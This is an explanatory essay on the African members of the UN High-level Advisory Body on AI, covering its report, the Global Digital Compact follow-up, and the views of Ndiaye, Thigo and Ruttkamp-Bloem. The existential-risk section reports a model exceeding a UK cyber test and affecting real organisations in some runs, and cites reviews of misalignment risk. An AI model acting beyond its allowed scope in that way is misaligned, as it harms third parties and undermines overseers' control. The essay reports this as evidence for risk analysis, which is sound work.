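# The African Members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI

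## The Advisory Body, its report and Africa's place in both

The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI, or the Advisory Body) was a group of 39 experts who worked from October 2023 to September 2024 on how states might govern AI together. AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and practices that shape how people build and use the technology. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024. Five of the Advisory Body's members came from Africa, whose governments had mostly stayed outside earlier international agreements on AI.

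The UN first proposed such a body in 2020. Under the terms of reference printed in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), Secretary-General António Guterres could choose members from government nominees and a public call, with a balance of gender, age, region and expertise. The United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* reports over 2,000 nominations, while the Advisory Body's slide deck, also called *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), reports more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. The 39 members Guterres picked came from 33 countries and included ministers, professors and company executives. They all served in a personal capacity and did not formally speak for their employers.

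The members held more than 40 working group meetings and met in person three times, in New York, Geneva and Singapore. They published an interim report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after starting. They spent the spring of 2024 consulting, receiving over 250 written submissions and holding 18 expert sessions, called "deep dives", on subjects such as agriculture, health and data. An annex to the final report lists 47 engagements between January and May 2024, of which the Advisory Body labelled 15 Europe and only two Africa. The labels seem to be based on where an event took place (a dialogue between the African Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, counts as European), so they probably understate how many Africans took part.

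### The five members, and who counts as African

The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists the posts the five African members held at the time. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye lectured at Cheikh Hamidou Kane Digital University in Senegal and was helping the African Union draft its AI strategy. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem headed the philosophy department at the University of Pretoria in South Africa and had led the group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Philip Thigo advised Kenya's presidency on technology. Mohamed Farahat, an Egyptian lawyer, was vice-chair of the advisory group of the North African Internet Governance Forum. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, advised the Mozilla Foundation on AI accountability and was an adjunct assistant professor at Trinity College Dublin.

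The count of five African members is a judgement, because it leaves out James Manyika, one of the two co-chairs. When Guterres announced the membership, the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) listed a country beside almost every name, including Ethiopia for Birhane and Zimbabwe for Manyika, which makes six Africans. Manyika took a degree at the University of Zimbabwe, but he sat on the body as a senior vice president of Google-Alphabet, and his views are hard to treat as a perspective from the continent. Birhane also worked abroad, in Ireland, so the distinction is not a clean one. Five members are 13 percent of the body and six are 15 percent, both well below the 28 percent of UN member states that are African.

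### What the members found missing

The interim report had set out five guiding principles for any new international institution, and the final report kept them:

1. AI governance should be inclusive, by and for the benefit of all.
2. It must serve the public interest.
3. It should go in step with data governance and the promotion of data commons, meaning pools of data that many parties may use.
4. It must be universal, networked and rooted in collaboration between governments, companies, researchers and civil society.
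5. It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments such as the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 development aims for 2030.

The Advisory Body assessed existing efforts against the first principle by checking which governments were party to seven international AI initiatives. These were the OECD and G20 AI principles (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024), a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024). Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118 were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and other countries, such as the United States and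 Canada.

The members sampled only prominent initiatives that spanned several regions and had a track for governments. They left out everything done at the UN, including the UNESCO recommendation, and everything done within one region, such as the African Union's work. Several of the seven initiatives also came from groups with restricted membership. One is a G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have been party to all seven. The count therefore shows quite well which governments took part when a handful of influential forums wrote their texts, but it can't show that African governments were idle on AI or that the 118 would have declined an invitation.

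### The survey of experts

The members also asked the office of the UN's technology envoy to poll experts around the world on their fears about AI. It surveyed 348 people from 68 countries between 13 and 25 May 2024. The organisers invited people from their own and the Advisory Body's networks, then added others by referral, particularly from regions with little voice in AI debates. Half the respondents were nationals of countries in the Western group, and 67 (19 percent) were African nationals. Respondents rated from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned) their concern that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months.

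Overall, 71 percent were concerned or very concerned. Africans were the most worried, with an average of 4.26 against 3.98 for the whole sample and 3.93 for the Western group. The gap varied a good deal by type of harm:

| Harm | African respondents | Western group |
|---|---|---|
| Use by states in armed conflict | 4.45 | 4.03 |
| Unequal control and ownership of AI | 4.29 | 4.06 |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 4.24 | 3.79 |
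| Damage to information integrity | 4.23 | 4.28 |
| Inaccurate AI output in critical fields such as medicine | 4.03 | 3.53 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 3.32 | 2.95 |

The last row covers loss of human control over AI agents. Both groups put it near the bottom, but the Africans rated it higher than the Westerners did, which is some evidence against the idea that only people in rich countries worry about it. The evidence is weak, because 67 people reached through professional networks are not a representative sample of a continent's experts. The 18-month horizon also ended in November 2025, and none of the 14 items was about human extinction.

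### The seven recommendations

Four of the seven recommendations concern knowledge and coordination. The members proposed an international scientific panel to report every year on AI's capabilities and risks; a twice-yearly policy dialogue between governments, with companies and civil society taking part; an exchange to bring order to the growing number of technical standards; and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to coordinate the rest. The other three concern who gets to use and build AI, and bear most directly on Africa.

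The first of them is a capacity development network that would link training and research centres affiliated with the UN, ideally with at least one or two in each region. It would give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to trainers, data and the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Users would share machines by time slot, so a team in one place could use idle hardware in another. Public officials would get training in AI governance. The proposal responds to a severe shortage of computing power. By the Advisory Body's count, none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, and only one African country appeared in the top 300. (The members called this a proxy, because most such clusters lack the graphics processors that advanced AI needs.) They also noted that Africans will make up a third of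 the world's workforce by the middle of this century.

Such a network needs money, so the second proposal was a global fund for AI. Governments, companies and philanthropists would contribute in cash or in kind, and an independent board would spend the contributions on shared computing, datasets and testing tools. The members put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1 percent of private investment in AI in 2023. By comparison, the digital stream of an existing UN development fund had financed a single project, worth $250,000. The members acknowledged that the new fund would not pay for frontier AI development, which even rich countries struggle to afford. The aim was to "put a floor under the AI divide". Their examples are modest: small and medium-sized models that could train farmers in their own language, a place where developers can adapt open models with local data,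 and high-quality datasets that no company has a commercial reason to build.

The third proposal, a global AI data framework, addresses what the members called "missing" data. About half of the leading health datasets, for instance, trace back to a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. A model trained on such data may work badly for people who are missing from it. The framework would set common definitions and standards for recording where training data came from. It would also provide templates for contracts and for data trusts, in which trustees control access to a group's data on the group's terms while the people in the group keep their legal rights.

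The framework would be useful but limited for a country worried about digital colonialism, the charge that foreign companies take a region's data and markets while value and control stay abroad. The members wrote that the framework would create no new rights over data and need not be binding law. An African health ministry would therefore have a better contract to offer a foreign company, but would still have to get the company to sign it.

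### Why there is no AI agency

The terms of reference had raised the possibility of a new international agency for AI, but the members decided against recommending one for the time being. Their consultations persuaded them that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Feedback on the interim report also suggested that states would have to agree treaty obligations before any institution could enforce them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the obvious model, fits badly because nuclear programmes need specific materials that states largely control, whereas AI capabilities are spread across companies and countries and are much easier to hide.

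The Advisory Body named developments that might justify starting a formal process: the prospect of systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that investigators cannot trace to any responsible person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". The members conceded that waiting for the threat to appear may make a response too late, so they wanted the scientific panel to watch for signs of it.

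The final report disappointed some who had followed the work closely. Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights in digital policy and had supported the members throughout the year, argued in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that the advisory body had promised in its interim report to ask which functions AI governance needs before asking which institutions should perform them. It said the final version instead fills gaps in existing arrangements and gives less weight to aligning rules with human rights standards. It also feared that a central office, probably in New York, would give civil society fewer opportunities to take part than the UN's scattered forums do.

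The members had already partly defended their approach in the final report, writing that they had considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year and that one light office would cost less than separate support for each new body. This answers the criticism about ambition better than the one about access. From an African perspective, there is also a tension in the criticism, because Global Partners Digital wanted risk monitoring and harmonised standards in place before work began on widening access to AI, and that order could mean a long wait for countries with almost no compute.

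### Who wrote what

A resemblance between a member's views and the final report is weak evidence of that member's influence, which can be shown only from members' own statements or other records of the work. The report carries a notice that it represents a "majority consensus" and that members need not endorse every point, and nobody signed any part of it. Some passages do match members' backgrounds. Ndiaye had overseen the purchase of Senegal's supercomputer, and the report has pages on compute. Ruttkamp-Bloem had led the drafting of the UNESCO recommendation, which the report refers to repeatedly. But a passage often fits several members. The section on data trusts would suit an African member worried about data leaving the continent, and it would equally suit Sharad Sharma, whose Indian foundation designs public digital infrastructure.

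### What became of the proposals

Governments acted on part of the package on 22 September 2024, three days after the report was published, when heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. They committed themselves to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue but were more guarded about the other proposals. They did not set up the proposed fund, but asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took it into account. They also asked for a proposal for a UN office to coordinate digital work. They called for cooperation on representative datasets, but the Advisory Body concedes in its slides that the Compact's references to data governance still "need to be worked on". At the same summit, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a $120 million fund for AI education and training around the world.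 Google controls this fund, which is about a third of the low estimate for one year of the proposed global fund.

Both of the proposals that governments accepted outright have been carried out. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists eight people under African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. That is 20 percent of the Panel, a larger share than Africans had on the Advisory Body, but it is again difficult to decide whom to count, since four of the eight hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. None of the five sits on the Panel, and neither does any of the other 34 Advisory Body members.

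In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technologies, launched another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, described it in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (2026). Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, co-chairs the commission, and the other Africans she mentions are an African Union commissioner, the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, and the telecoms company MTN. She does not name any of the Advisory Body's five African members.

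Munga doubts that another forum will help unless it produces something practical. Africa still has under 1 percent of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5 percent of its AI specialists can get the compute they need. A separate $60 billion Africa AI Fund, set out in a declaration on AI for the continent, had yet to take off when she wrote. The commission's predecessor, which worked on broadband, issued more than seventy policy recommendations over fifteen years, but only 36 percent of people in Africa use the internet.

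## Seydina Moussa Ndiaye and Philip Thigo on dependence, data and state capacity

Ndiaye and Thigo both fear that Africans will come to depend on AI that they neither own nor control. Ndiaye is a computer scientist who advises governments. According to Fudan University's *Seydina Moussa Ndiaye* (2026), he helped design Senegal's national AI and data strategy. Thigo is serving as Kenya's special envoy on technology, and the profile *Ambassador Philip Thigo* on the site of the UN's Internet Governance Forum lists him under "Government". Much of what he says in public therefore also promotes Kenya, and some of it is a pitch to investors.

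### Ndiaye's argument about colonization

"The biggest threat for me is colonization," Ndiaye said in January 2024, in an interview published as UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa*. His argument has five steps:

1. Multinational companies own most of the data that people generate in Africa.
2. These companies build their infrastructure outside the continent.
3. Most African AI experts work outside it too.
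4. The companies may therefore impose their own products across Africa and leave no room for local ones.
5. African regulation is weak, so companies could also use the continent to test technologies that nobody has yet mastered.

Ndiaye gave no figures, and some steps in his argument are better supported than others. The claim about infrastructure is solid, since Africa has so few data centres. The claim about data is harder to assess. Foreign companies hold what Africans post on social media or type into chatbots, but African hospitals, banks and ministries also hold a lot of data, and Ndiaye did not say how he compared the two. On talent, experts have an obvious reason to leave when so few can get the compute they need at home, but that does not show how many have left.

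The fourth step is a prediction, and Ndiaye later complicated it. In an interview around 2025, he told Ula Rutkowska of Apolitical, an organisation that works with public servants, that many African communities were already building AI projects and that governments were less engaged. If so, multinationals are only part of the problem, because a ministry that ignores local developers can also crowd them out.

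The fifth step is mostly conjecture. Ndiaye imagined companies combining AI with biotechnology and testing chips on people in Africa "without anyone knowing". He named no company, country or trial, and secret tests would be hard to verify.

Some evidence supports a milder version, in which institutions buy AI products that don't work well and the public hears little about it. Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the UN, described such cases at a roundtable on 20 February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). She said universities in Nigeria and South Africa had used AI to grade standardised exams, and students struggled to contest their scores. She also said suppliers are bombarding African governments with products, many of them unnecessary, and that her searches for "Africa" in databases of AI incidents return results about African Americans.

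### The African Union's strategy and what states have done

Ndiaye's remedies are mostly tasks for African governments. He helped draft the African Union's AI strategy, which the union's Executive Council endorsed in July 2024. As he summarised it for Rutkowska, it has 15 recommendations in five areas: getting the most benefit from AI, building expertise, minimising risks, raising public and private investment, and cooperating within Africa and beyond. He considers agriculture and health the most promising sectors. He finished a doctorate on AI in agriculture more than twenty years ago and thinks the methods he used then would still help farmers, so he sees the obstacle there as a lack of political will. In health, he sees it as a lack of access to data.

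Ndiaye also wants a continental legal framework that would keep data collected in Africa on the continent, because no single country can stand up to the big technology companies. This goes much further than the UN data framework, which would have created no new rights. It would also be slow to put in place. African heads of state adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it took until 2023 for enough countries to ratify it. Keeping data in Africa is also costly while the continent has so few data centres. Ndiaye accepts that storing the data achieves little unless Africans also build something with it.

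Ndiaye recommends that each country have a single institution with a mandate to carry out the national strategy, its own budget and the standing to coordinate ministries. For generative AI, which produces text or images, he advises against starting from scratch. Developers can download an open model that somebody else has already trained at great expense, and train it further on African data. This costs far less and can reduce bias. It requires suitable data, however, and Thigo has pointed out that much of Kenya's data is oral or visual and has never been digitised. In the longer term, Ndiaye wants African researchers to look for kinds of AI that need less data and computing power.

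African governments have so far written more AI strategies than they have carried out. Ndiaye told Rutkowska that many national strategies "remain documents without real implementation". At an event in February 2026, Okolo counted about 20 strategies and two draft policy frameworks across the continent, and Thigo said that Africa has strategies but not policies.

Kenya has gone a little further than most. In the January 2026 issue of *TechPlomacy*, the newsletter of Kenya's Office of the Special Envoy on Technology, Thigo's staff reported that they and a partner institute had cut a list of 40 possible uses of AI to 17 "missions" and planned to close projects that stall. Someone could at least check this plan, but it is a government office's description of its own intentions, and the newsletter gives no results for the 17 missions.

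### Thigo's foundations

Thigo thinks debates about AI should start with more basic needs than models and chips. He told Rutkowska in 2025 that before a country can make good use of either, it needs data about its own farms, clinics and schools; internet connections and electricity; basic scientific and technical skills taught from primary school onwards; a government, including parliament and the courts, that can regulate a fast-changing technology; and finance that does not push it further into debt.

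Thigo argues that lenders designed public-private partnerships for roads and bridges and do not know how to value technology. Investors let the big American companies run without profit for years but rarely do the same for African ventures. He jokes that today's technology giants would not exist if they had been African. He also complains that a country with an economy of under $100 billion cannot bargain as an equal with a company worth $3 trillion.

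He supports the case with figures that hold up fairly well, with two exceptions:

| Thigo's figure | When he gave it | How it stands up |
|---|---|---|
| 24 percent of people in Eastern Africa are online | 2025 | Plausible, given 36 percent for the whole continent |
| 42 percent, later 46 percent, of Kenyans are online | 2025 and March 2026 | Plausible as a year's growth |
| Over 600 million Africans lack electricity | 2025 | Close to the International Energy Agency's estimate |
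| 95 percent of Kenya's energy is green | March 2026 | Fits electricity only, for which his own office wrote "more than 90 percent"; most vehicles run on oil |
| Kenya is the biggest user of ChatGPT | February 2026 | Can only be true as a share of internet users, not in total |

The figures from March 2026 come from TelecomTV's *Kenya's tech envoy outlines AI strategy for developing nations*, an interview at a forum run by the Chinese company Huawei. Thigo spoke there as an envoy seeking investment and called the "global majority" a stock that companies would want to hold for the future.

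### Sharing computers and paying less for models

Few African countries can afford large-scale computing, and Thigo thinks it makes no economic sense for each country to buy its own. He told Rutkowska that a few countries should host the machines and the others should use them remotely. He said Kenya has clean power and good broadband but too little work to keep such machines fully used, and that its neighbours could supply the rest of the work.

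The obvious worry is that a neighbour's health or tax records would then sit in Kenya. Thigo wants agreements that would protect a country's data abroad in the way embassies are protected. An embassy stands on foreign soil, but the host state may not enter it at will. For this to work, the countries would need common rules on moving data across borders, and the country storing its data abroad would have to trust the host to respect them in a crisis. The host would still control the power supply and the cables. Kenya also stands to gain as the host, so Thigo's advice to the region serves his own government's interest.

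A smaller version of the idea, limited to research, may be easier to start because research data raises fewer sovereignty problems than government records do. On the day of the February roundtable, the University of Cape Town announced an African Compute Initiative. Jonathan Shock, the mathematician who directs the university's AI work, said its computing centre has room to spare and will offer processors and a cloud platform to researchers at other African universities.

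Thigo wants AI companies to charge African businesses less, as drug makers often do in poorer countries. His argument comes from a project in which dairy farmers use WhatsApp to reach an AI model that tracks milk deliveries, feed, weather and the health of individual cows. He says it doubled farmers' income in six months. He did not say how many farmers took part or how similar farmers did without it, so the figure is best treated as a claim by the project's sponsor. He also learned from the project that small firms can't afford to expand such services at current prices for models and computing.

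The comparison is limited because another dose of a medicine can cost very little to make, whereas each answer from a large model uses processor time that the company could sell elsewhere. A company might still accept a thin margin to win a young market, and Thigo thinks these companies do want new markets and more data in languages such as Kiswahili. But such a discount would tie African firms more closely to the seller, which is presumably part of why he also asks for cheaper models built in Africa.

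### Foreign partners and the fear of dependence

At the February roundtable, Thigo warned of a "digital neocolonialism" that leaves African institutions as "mere implementers or users". Yet foreign companies are involved in nearly all the projects he is proudest of. Kenya built a climate model with IBM and a university in Abu Dhabi, then adapted it for flood and landslide warnings with the Red Cross, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon. The dairy service runs on Meta's WhatsApp. In January 2026 his office held talks with Uber and the satellite company Planet, and was interested in Planet's links to Microsoft and IBM. The newsletter that reported these talks also mentions "avoiding new forms of dependency". In March he praised Huawei as rugged, frugal and willing to go where others had not.

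A country without its own satellites or large models can either work with those who have them or wait while floods keep coming, so this is not simply hypocrisy. The terms of that work matter, and Thigo has offered good tests for them. He told the roundtable that governments should write safety benchmarks and audit rights into contracts before they buy, when companies still want their business. He said they should never rely on a single supplier and should keep a local option open, partly because domestic courts can reach a local company, while a dispute with a foreign one may end up in Silicon Valley. He also wants guidebooks for officials who negotiate with these companies.

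Kenya passes one of these tests because it has many partners from rival countries. It is hard to say whether it passes the others, because Thigo's accounts of the projects leave out who owns the data and the adapted models, whether Kenya can audit them, and what would happen to the dairy farmers if Meta changed its terms. Publishing the contracts would answer most of these questions.

Ndiaye's position has a similar weakness, because foreign companies train most of the open models he wants Africans to adapt. Depending on a downloaded model is safer, since its maker can't take the copy back or raise the price, but users still rely on outsiders for the next version and for the chips to run it.

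### Kenya in the safety network and at the Environment Assembly

Thigo has also tried to bring Kenya into government discussions of AI safety. Kenya was the only African founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brought together government bodies that test advanced models when it was formed in November 2024. He told Rutkowska that geopolitics dominates the safety debate, and that his team instead starts from inclusivity and trust and treats safety and security as what makes the technology resilient. He described the team's contribution only in general terms, so it is difficult to tell what difference Kenya's membership makes to the network's work.

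Naliaka (2025) reports in *Kenya champions sustainable AI in draft resolution for UN Environment Assembly* that Thigo presented the Kenyan draft, on AI's environmental footprint, in October 2025. It sought a global stocktake and voluntary guidelines. Delegates argued over it for almost two weeks in December. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), many found the passages on water and energy too prescriptive, while others replied that AI's effects on both are well documented. Delegates dropped wording on the whole life cycle of AI systems, from mining minerals to disposing of hardware.

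The resolution governments adopted on 12 December encourages them to improve environmental data, help developing countries build public data systems and minimise AI's environmental impacts. It asks the UN Environment Programme, if it has the resources, to use AI in its own work under human oversight, publish an information report on AI's environmental benefits and risks, and help states share experience voluntarily. It does not require any government or company to measure or reduce its use of water or electricity. The EU co-sponsored the resolution, but the Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* calls the final version "less ambitious than what we had hoped for".

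Press coverage in Kenya was more generous. In *Kenya takes global lead as Amb. Philip Thigo champions Africa's role*, Orwongo (2025) wrote that the resolution calls for global standards across the AI life cycle, which it doesn't. The article also quotes Thigo, a diplomat celebrating a diplomatic success, as saying that the agreement "ensures" that AI development reflects the needs of the Global South. Kenya did make AI a new area of work for the UN's environmental agency, which will produce a first report if it receives funding.

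### Should Africa redefine existential risk?

Existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. At the February roundtable, Thigo argued that Africans have to "redefine what existential risk for Africa on AI means". He scoffed at the idea of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa and put the chance of such scenarios at "nil", though he still wanted a few scientists to study models that go rogue. He said the real risks are threats to democracy and social harmony, which are likely and get less attention. He had already called AI built without African knowledge and cultures "almost a civilization extinction story" and objected to systems that erode human agency by creating dependence.

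He offered this as a "Kenyan understanding", warning that Africa is not homogeneous, and did not present the new definition as government policy. He was unusually frank for an official, saying that his public-sector colleagues think AI is ChatGPT. He also told African governments to stop competing over data centres, adding that "sometimes I stop being an ambassador".

The harms he has in mind are real. Shock told the same audience that organised disinformation already surrounds elections in Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, that it often targets women in politics, and that one person can now build an AI agent to run a campaign.

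Thigo's dismissal of the other risk is much weaker, because it depends on where the danger starts. No African state has nuclear weapons, but a nuclear war elsewhere would still damage African harvests and trade. Likewise, an AI system that escaped its developers' control could do harm wherever there is an internet connection. In UK government tests, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Under these artificial conditions, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Thigo's own worry about dependence also counts against him, because the more Kenyans rely on a handful of foreign models,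 the faster a failure in one of them would reach Kenya.

Nobody can know that "nil" is correct, either. The Advisory Body, which included Thigo, wrote in its final report that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to control it fully. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to seize control.

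The best recent evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. But they found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on that report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

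In November, a second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR also rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Thigo spoke months before any of this, but the evidence supports "low for now", and a risk that is low because models are weak will probably rise as they improve.

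A better defence of Thigo rests on what an African government can do with very few experts, not on the probability. Such a government can't make a model in California safer, but it can protect an election, put audit clauses in a contract and find out whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili. AI companies and richer governments already pay people to study loss of control, while hardly anyone keeps a record of AI harms in Africa, so one more Kenyan official would probably achieve more by working on those harms. The African experts in the Advisory Body's survey had similar priorities, and worried much less about unintended autonomous actions than about the use of AI in armed conflict.

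This is a good argument about how to divide a small budget, but it doesn't require a new definition. Extinction is permanent, while a country can recover from a stolen election. Using one term for both hides that difference and could make African delegates easier to ignore when other governments negotiate rules for the most powerful models. They have more than a quarter of the votes at the UN, and voting for such rules would take little of the expertise that Thigo wants to save. Some of his proposals would help with both kinds of risk. For example, if African scientists had the access to foreign models that he asks for, they could test those models for bad advice to Kenyans and for signs that humans could lose control of them.

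## Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and Mohamed Farahat on ethics, human rights and law

Ndiaye and Thigo worry mostly about who owns AI, while Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and Mohamed Farahat are more concerned with how it affects people's rights. Ruttkamp-Bloem is a philosopher who helped write the best-known international norms on AI, which do not bind states. Farahat is a lawyer in Egypt, where the authorities have used several binding laws against the people those laws should protect.

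### Drafting the UNESCO recommendation

In March 2020 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, appointed 24 experts to draft a global standard on the ethics of AI. They elected Ruttkamp-Bloem as chair, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*. The pandemic forced them to work online, but they had a first version by early May, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Governments then negotiated the text, so Ruttkamp-Bloem had more influence over the draft than over the final wording. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) puts the number of member states that took part in the negotiations at 102. UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation in November 2021.

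The Recommendation has four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. The clearest African contribution is a value the drafters first called "living in harmony". In *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, a Rathenau Instituut interview conducted before the adoption, Ruttkamp-Bloem traced this value to Ubuntu, an African ethic she summed up as "I am because we are". On this view, people who deny someone else's dignity also deny their own. The drafters combined Ubuntu with Latin American and Asian ideas about living in harmony with nature.

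States adopted the value under the name "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies". The text keeps the core idea that every human belongs to a greater whole, which thrives when all its parts can thrive. But the passages Ruttkamp-Bloem quoted in her lecture slides, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2023), do not name Ubuntu, and she found the same idea in Mahayana Buddhism and Daoism. It is also hard to say what the value changes in practice, since a government can endorse interconnectedness without sharing any AI chips. *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective* draws a much more demanding conclusion from Ubuntu, that people should put sharing above competition and distribute the benefits of AI fairly.

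### Trust has to be earned

Ruttkamp-Bloem thinks Europeans treat trustworthiness too much as a property of the machine, which should be robust, safe, accurate and explainable. She calls trustworthiness a "socio-technical concept", meaning that it also depends on how the people behind a system treat the people it affects. In her view, companies have to earn trust in every new setting and keep earning it.

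She gave two examples to the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society. In the first, self-driving car companies hire people in West Africa to label images of city traffic to train their models. She said the workers do this in sweatshop-like conditions, for almost no pay, on a technology they will never be able to use. The second is a "digital doctor" app that arrived in Tanzania with data only from the Global North and took almost two years to become useful.

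The labelling example supports her argument better than the app does, because an ordinary accuracy test on Tanzanian patients would have exposed the app's problem. Careful labelling makes a car's software more accurate, so the car does better on technical tests even though its maker treats the labellers badly. A regulator who looked only at the car would miss the mistreatment. But her example includes no company, country or wage, so nobody can check it.

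Her description of Europe is also a little unfair, because the EU's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI already included human oversight, privacy and diversity. The main difference is that she puts respect for users first.

People can also trust a friendly chatbot that is wrong, and patients may distrust a good diagnostic tool, so earning trust can't replace testing for accuracy. To address this, Ruttkamp-Bloem proposes teaching people enough about AI to ask hard questions, such as what happens to the footage from Johannesburg's surveillance cameras. Awareness campaigns rarely reach people without electricity, so she wants "digital ambassadors" to visit them in person. South Africa was trying to introduce such a programme when she gave the interview, and she said Rwanda had already run one successfully.

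### The warning about human-level AI

In April 2024 the IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, asked Ruttkamp-Bloem for the biggest misconception about AI in an interview published as *Reflections on AI*. She answered that many people think AI is already at human level or very close to it and feel compelled to adopt it, which she called "exceptionally dangerous".

The claim about capability was reasonable in 2024 but is now out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain tools for checking proofs by computer,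 certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is no longer a misconception that AI can match or beat people at some of the hardest intellectual work, but that doesn't oblige a company or a university to adopt it for everything.

Ruttkamp-Bloem's worry about schools depends less on what models can do. She had heard people say that generative AI would permanently improve African education, and she gave two reasons for doubt. Children in rural areas may not have access to the apps, and children without a teacher's guidance may not notice poor answers. The first reason still holds, since most people in Africa remain offline. The second probably holds too, since a child would struggle to notice a mistake, even if mistakes are rare.

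One could reasonably reply that a child without a teacher may have the most to gain, because the alternative could be no teaching at all. Only trials can show whether an unsupervised app is better than nothing, and Ruttkamp-Bloem cited none. But her warning is a good reason to run trials before a ministry buys the app for every school.

### Ethics as reasoning, law as the floor

In the abstract of a conference talk, printed in AIES's *Keynote Speakers* (2025), Ruttkamp-Bloem argues that AI ethics has gone wrong twice. She says that until about 2020, organisations mostly published abstract principles and said little about how to apply them. Then attention moved to technical methods, and people began to talk about safety instead of ethics, and risk instead of harm. She wants people to return to the reasons for having an ethics of AI, and to work out what a society needs to thrive with the technology.

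This criticism is partly fair, because a risk score averaged over a whole population can hide severe harm to a few people. But reasoning about a thriving society can't show whether a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. That requires experiments, so the technical work she is wary of is still necessary.

Ruttkamp-Bloem sees ethics as a way of reasoning that continues as the technology changes, and she told the Munich institute that it is "the first kind of flag" for human rights violations. Ethics has the advantage of speed, since a researcher or a worried parent can object to a new product in the week it comes out, while legislators can take years to respond.

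Ruttkamp-Bloem doesn't want ethics to replace law. In the same interview she called AI ethics soft law, meaning norms that guide states without binding them, and accepted that it sometimes can't do what human rights law can. She pointed to the fifth guiding principle in the Advisory Body's interim report, which she summarised as making international law "the bottom line". She called it "our" principle, which shows that she supported it but not that she proposed it. One of her reasons for wanting global rules is that some people will have no other protection.

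A common minimum standard leaves room for different customs. Ruttkamp-Bloem says all cultures value privacy, for example, but express it differently depending on whether they are individualist and built on rights or collectivist and built on duties. Suppose a company wants the records of a village clinic to train a diagnostic model. In the individualist tradition, each patient decides whether to share their record, and the neighbours have no say. In the collectivist tradition, relatives may expect to know a patient's diagnosis, but the village as a whole has a claim to privacy against outsiders. The paper on Ubuntu describes this combination of openness within the group and stronger protection for the group's privacy. The company would then need the village's agreement even if every patient it approached had signed a form. This would help protect the villagers it did not approach, because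 the records of half a village can reveal a lot about the other half.

The collectivist reading is worse for people who need to keep something from the group itself, such as a woman with HIV who fears that her family will throw her out. Ruttkamp-Bloem did not discuss such a case, but her rule that human rights law is the minimum seems to mean that a community can't take away the patient's own protection, though it can add protection against outsiders.

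### Does soft law lead to binding law?

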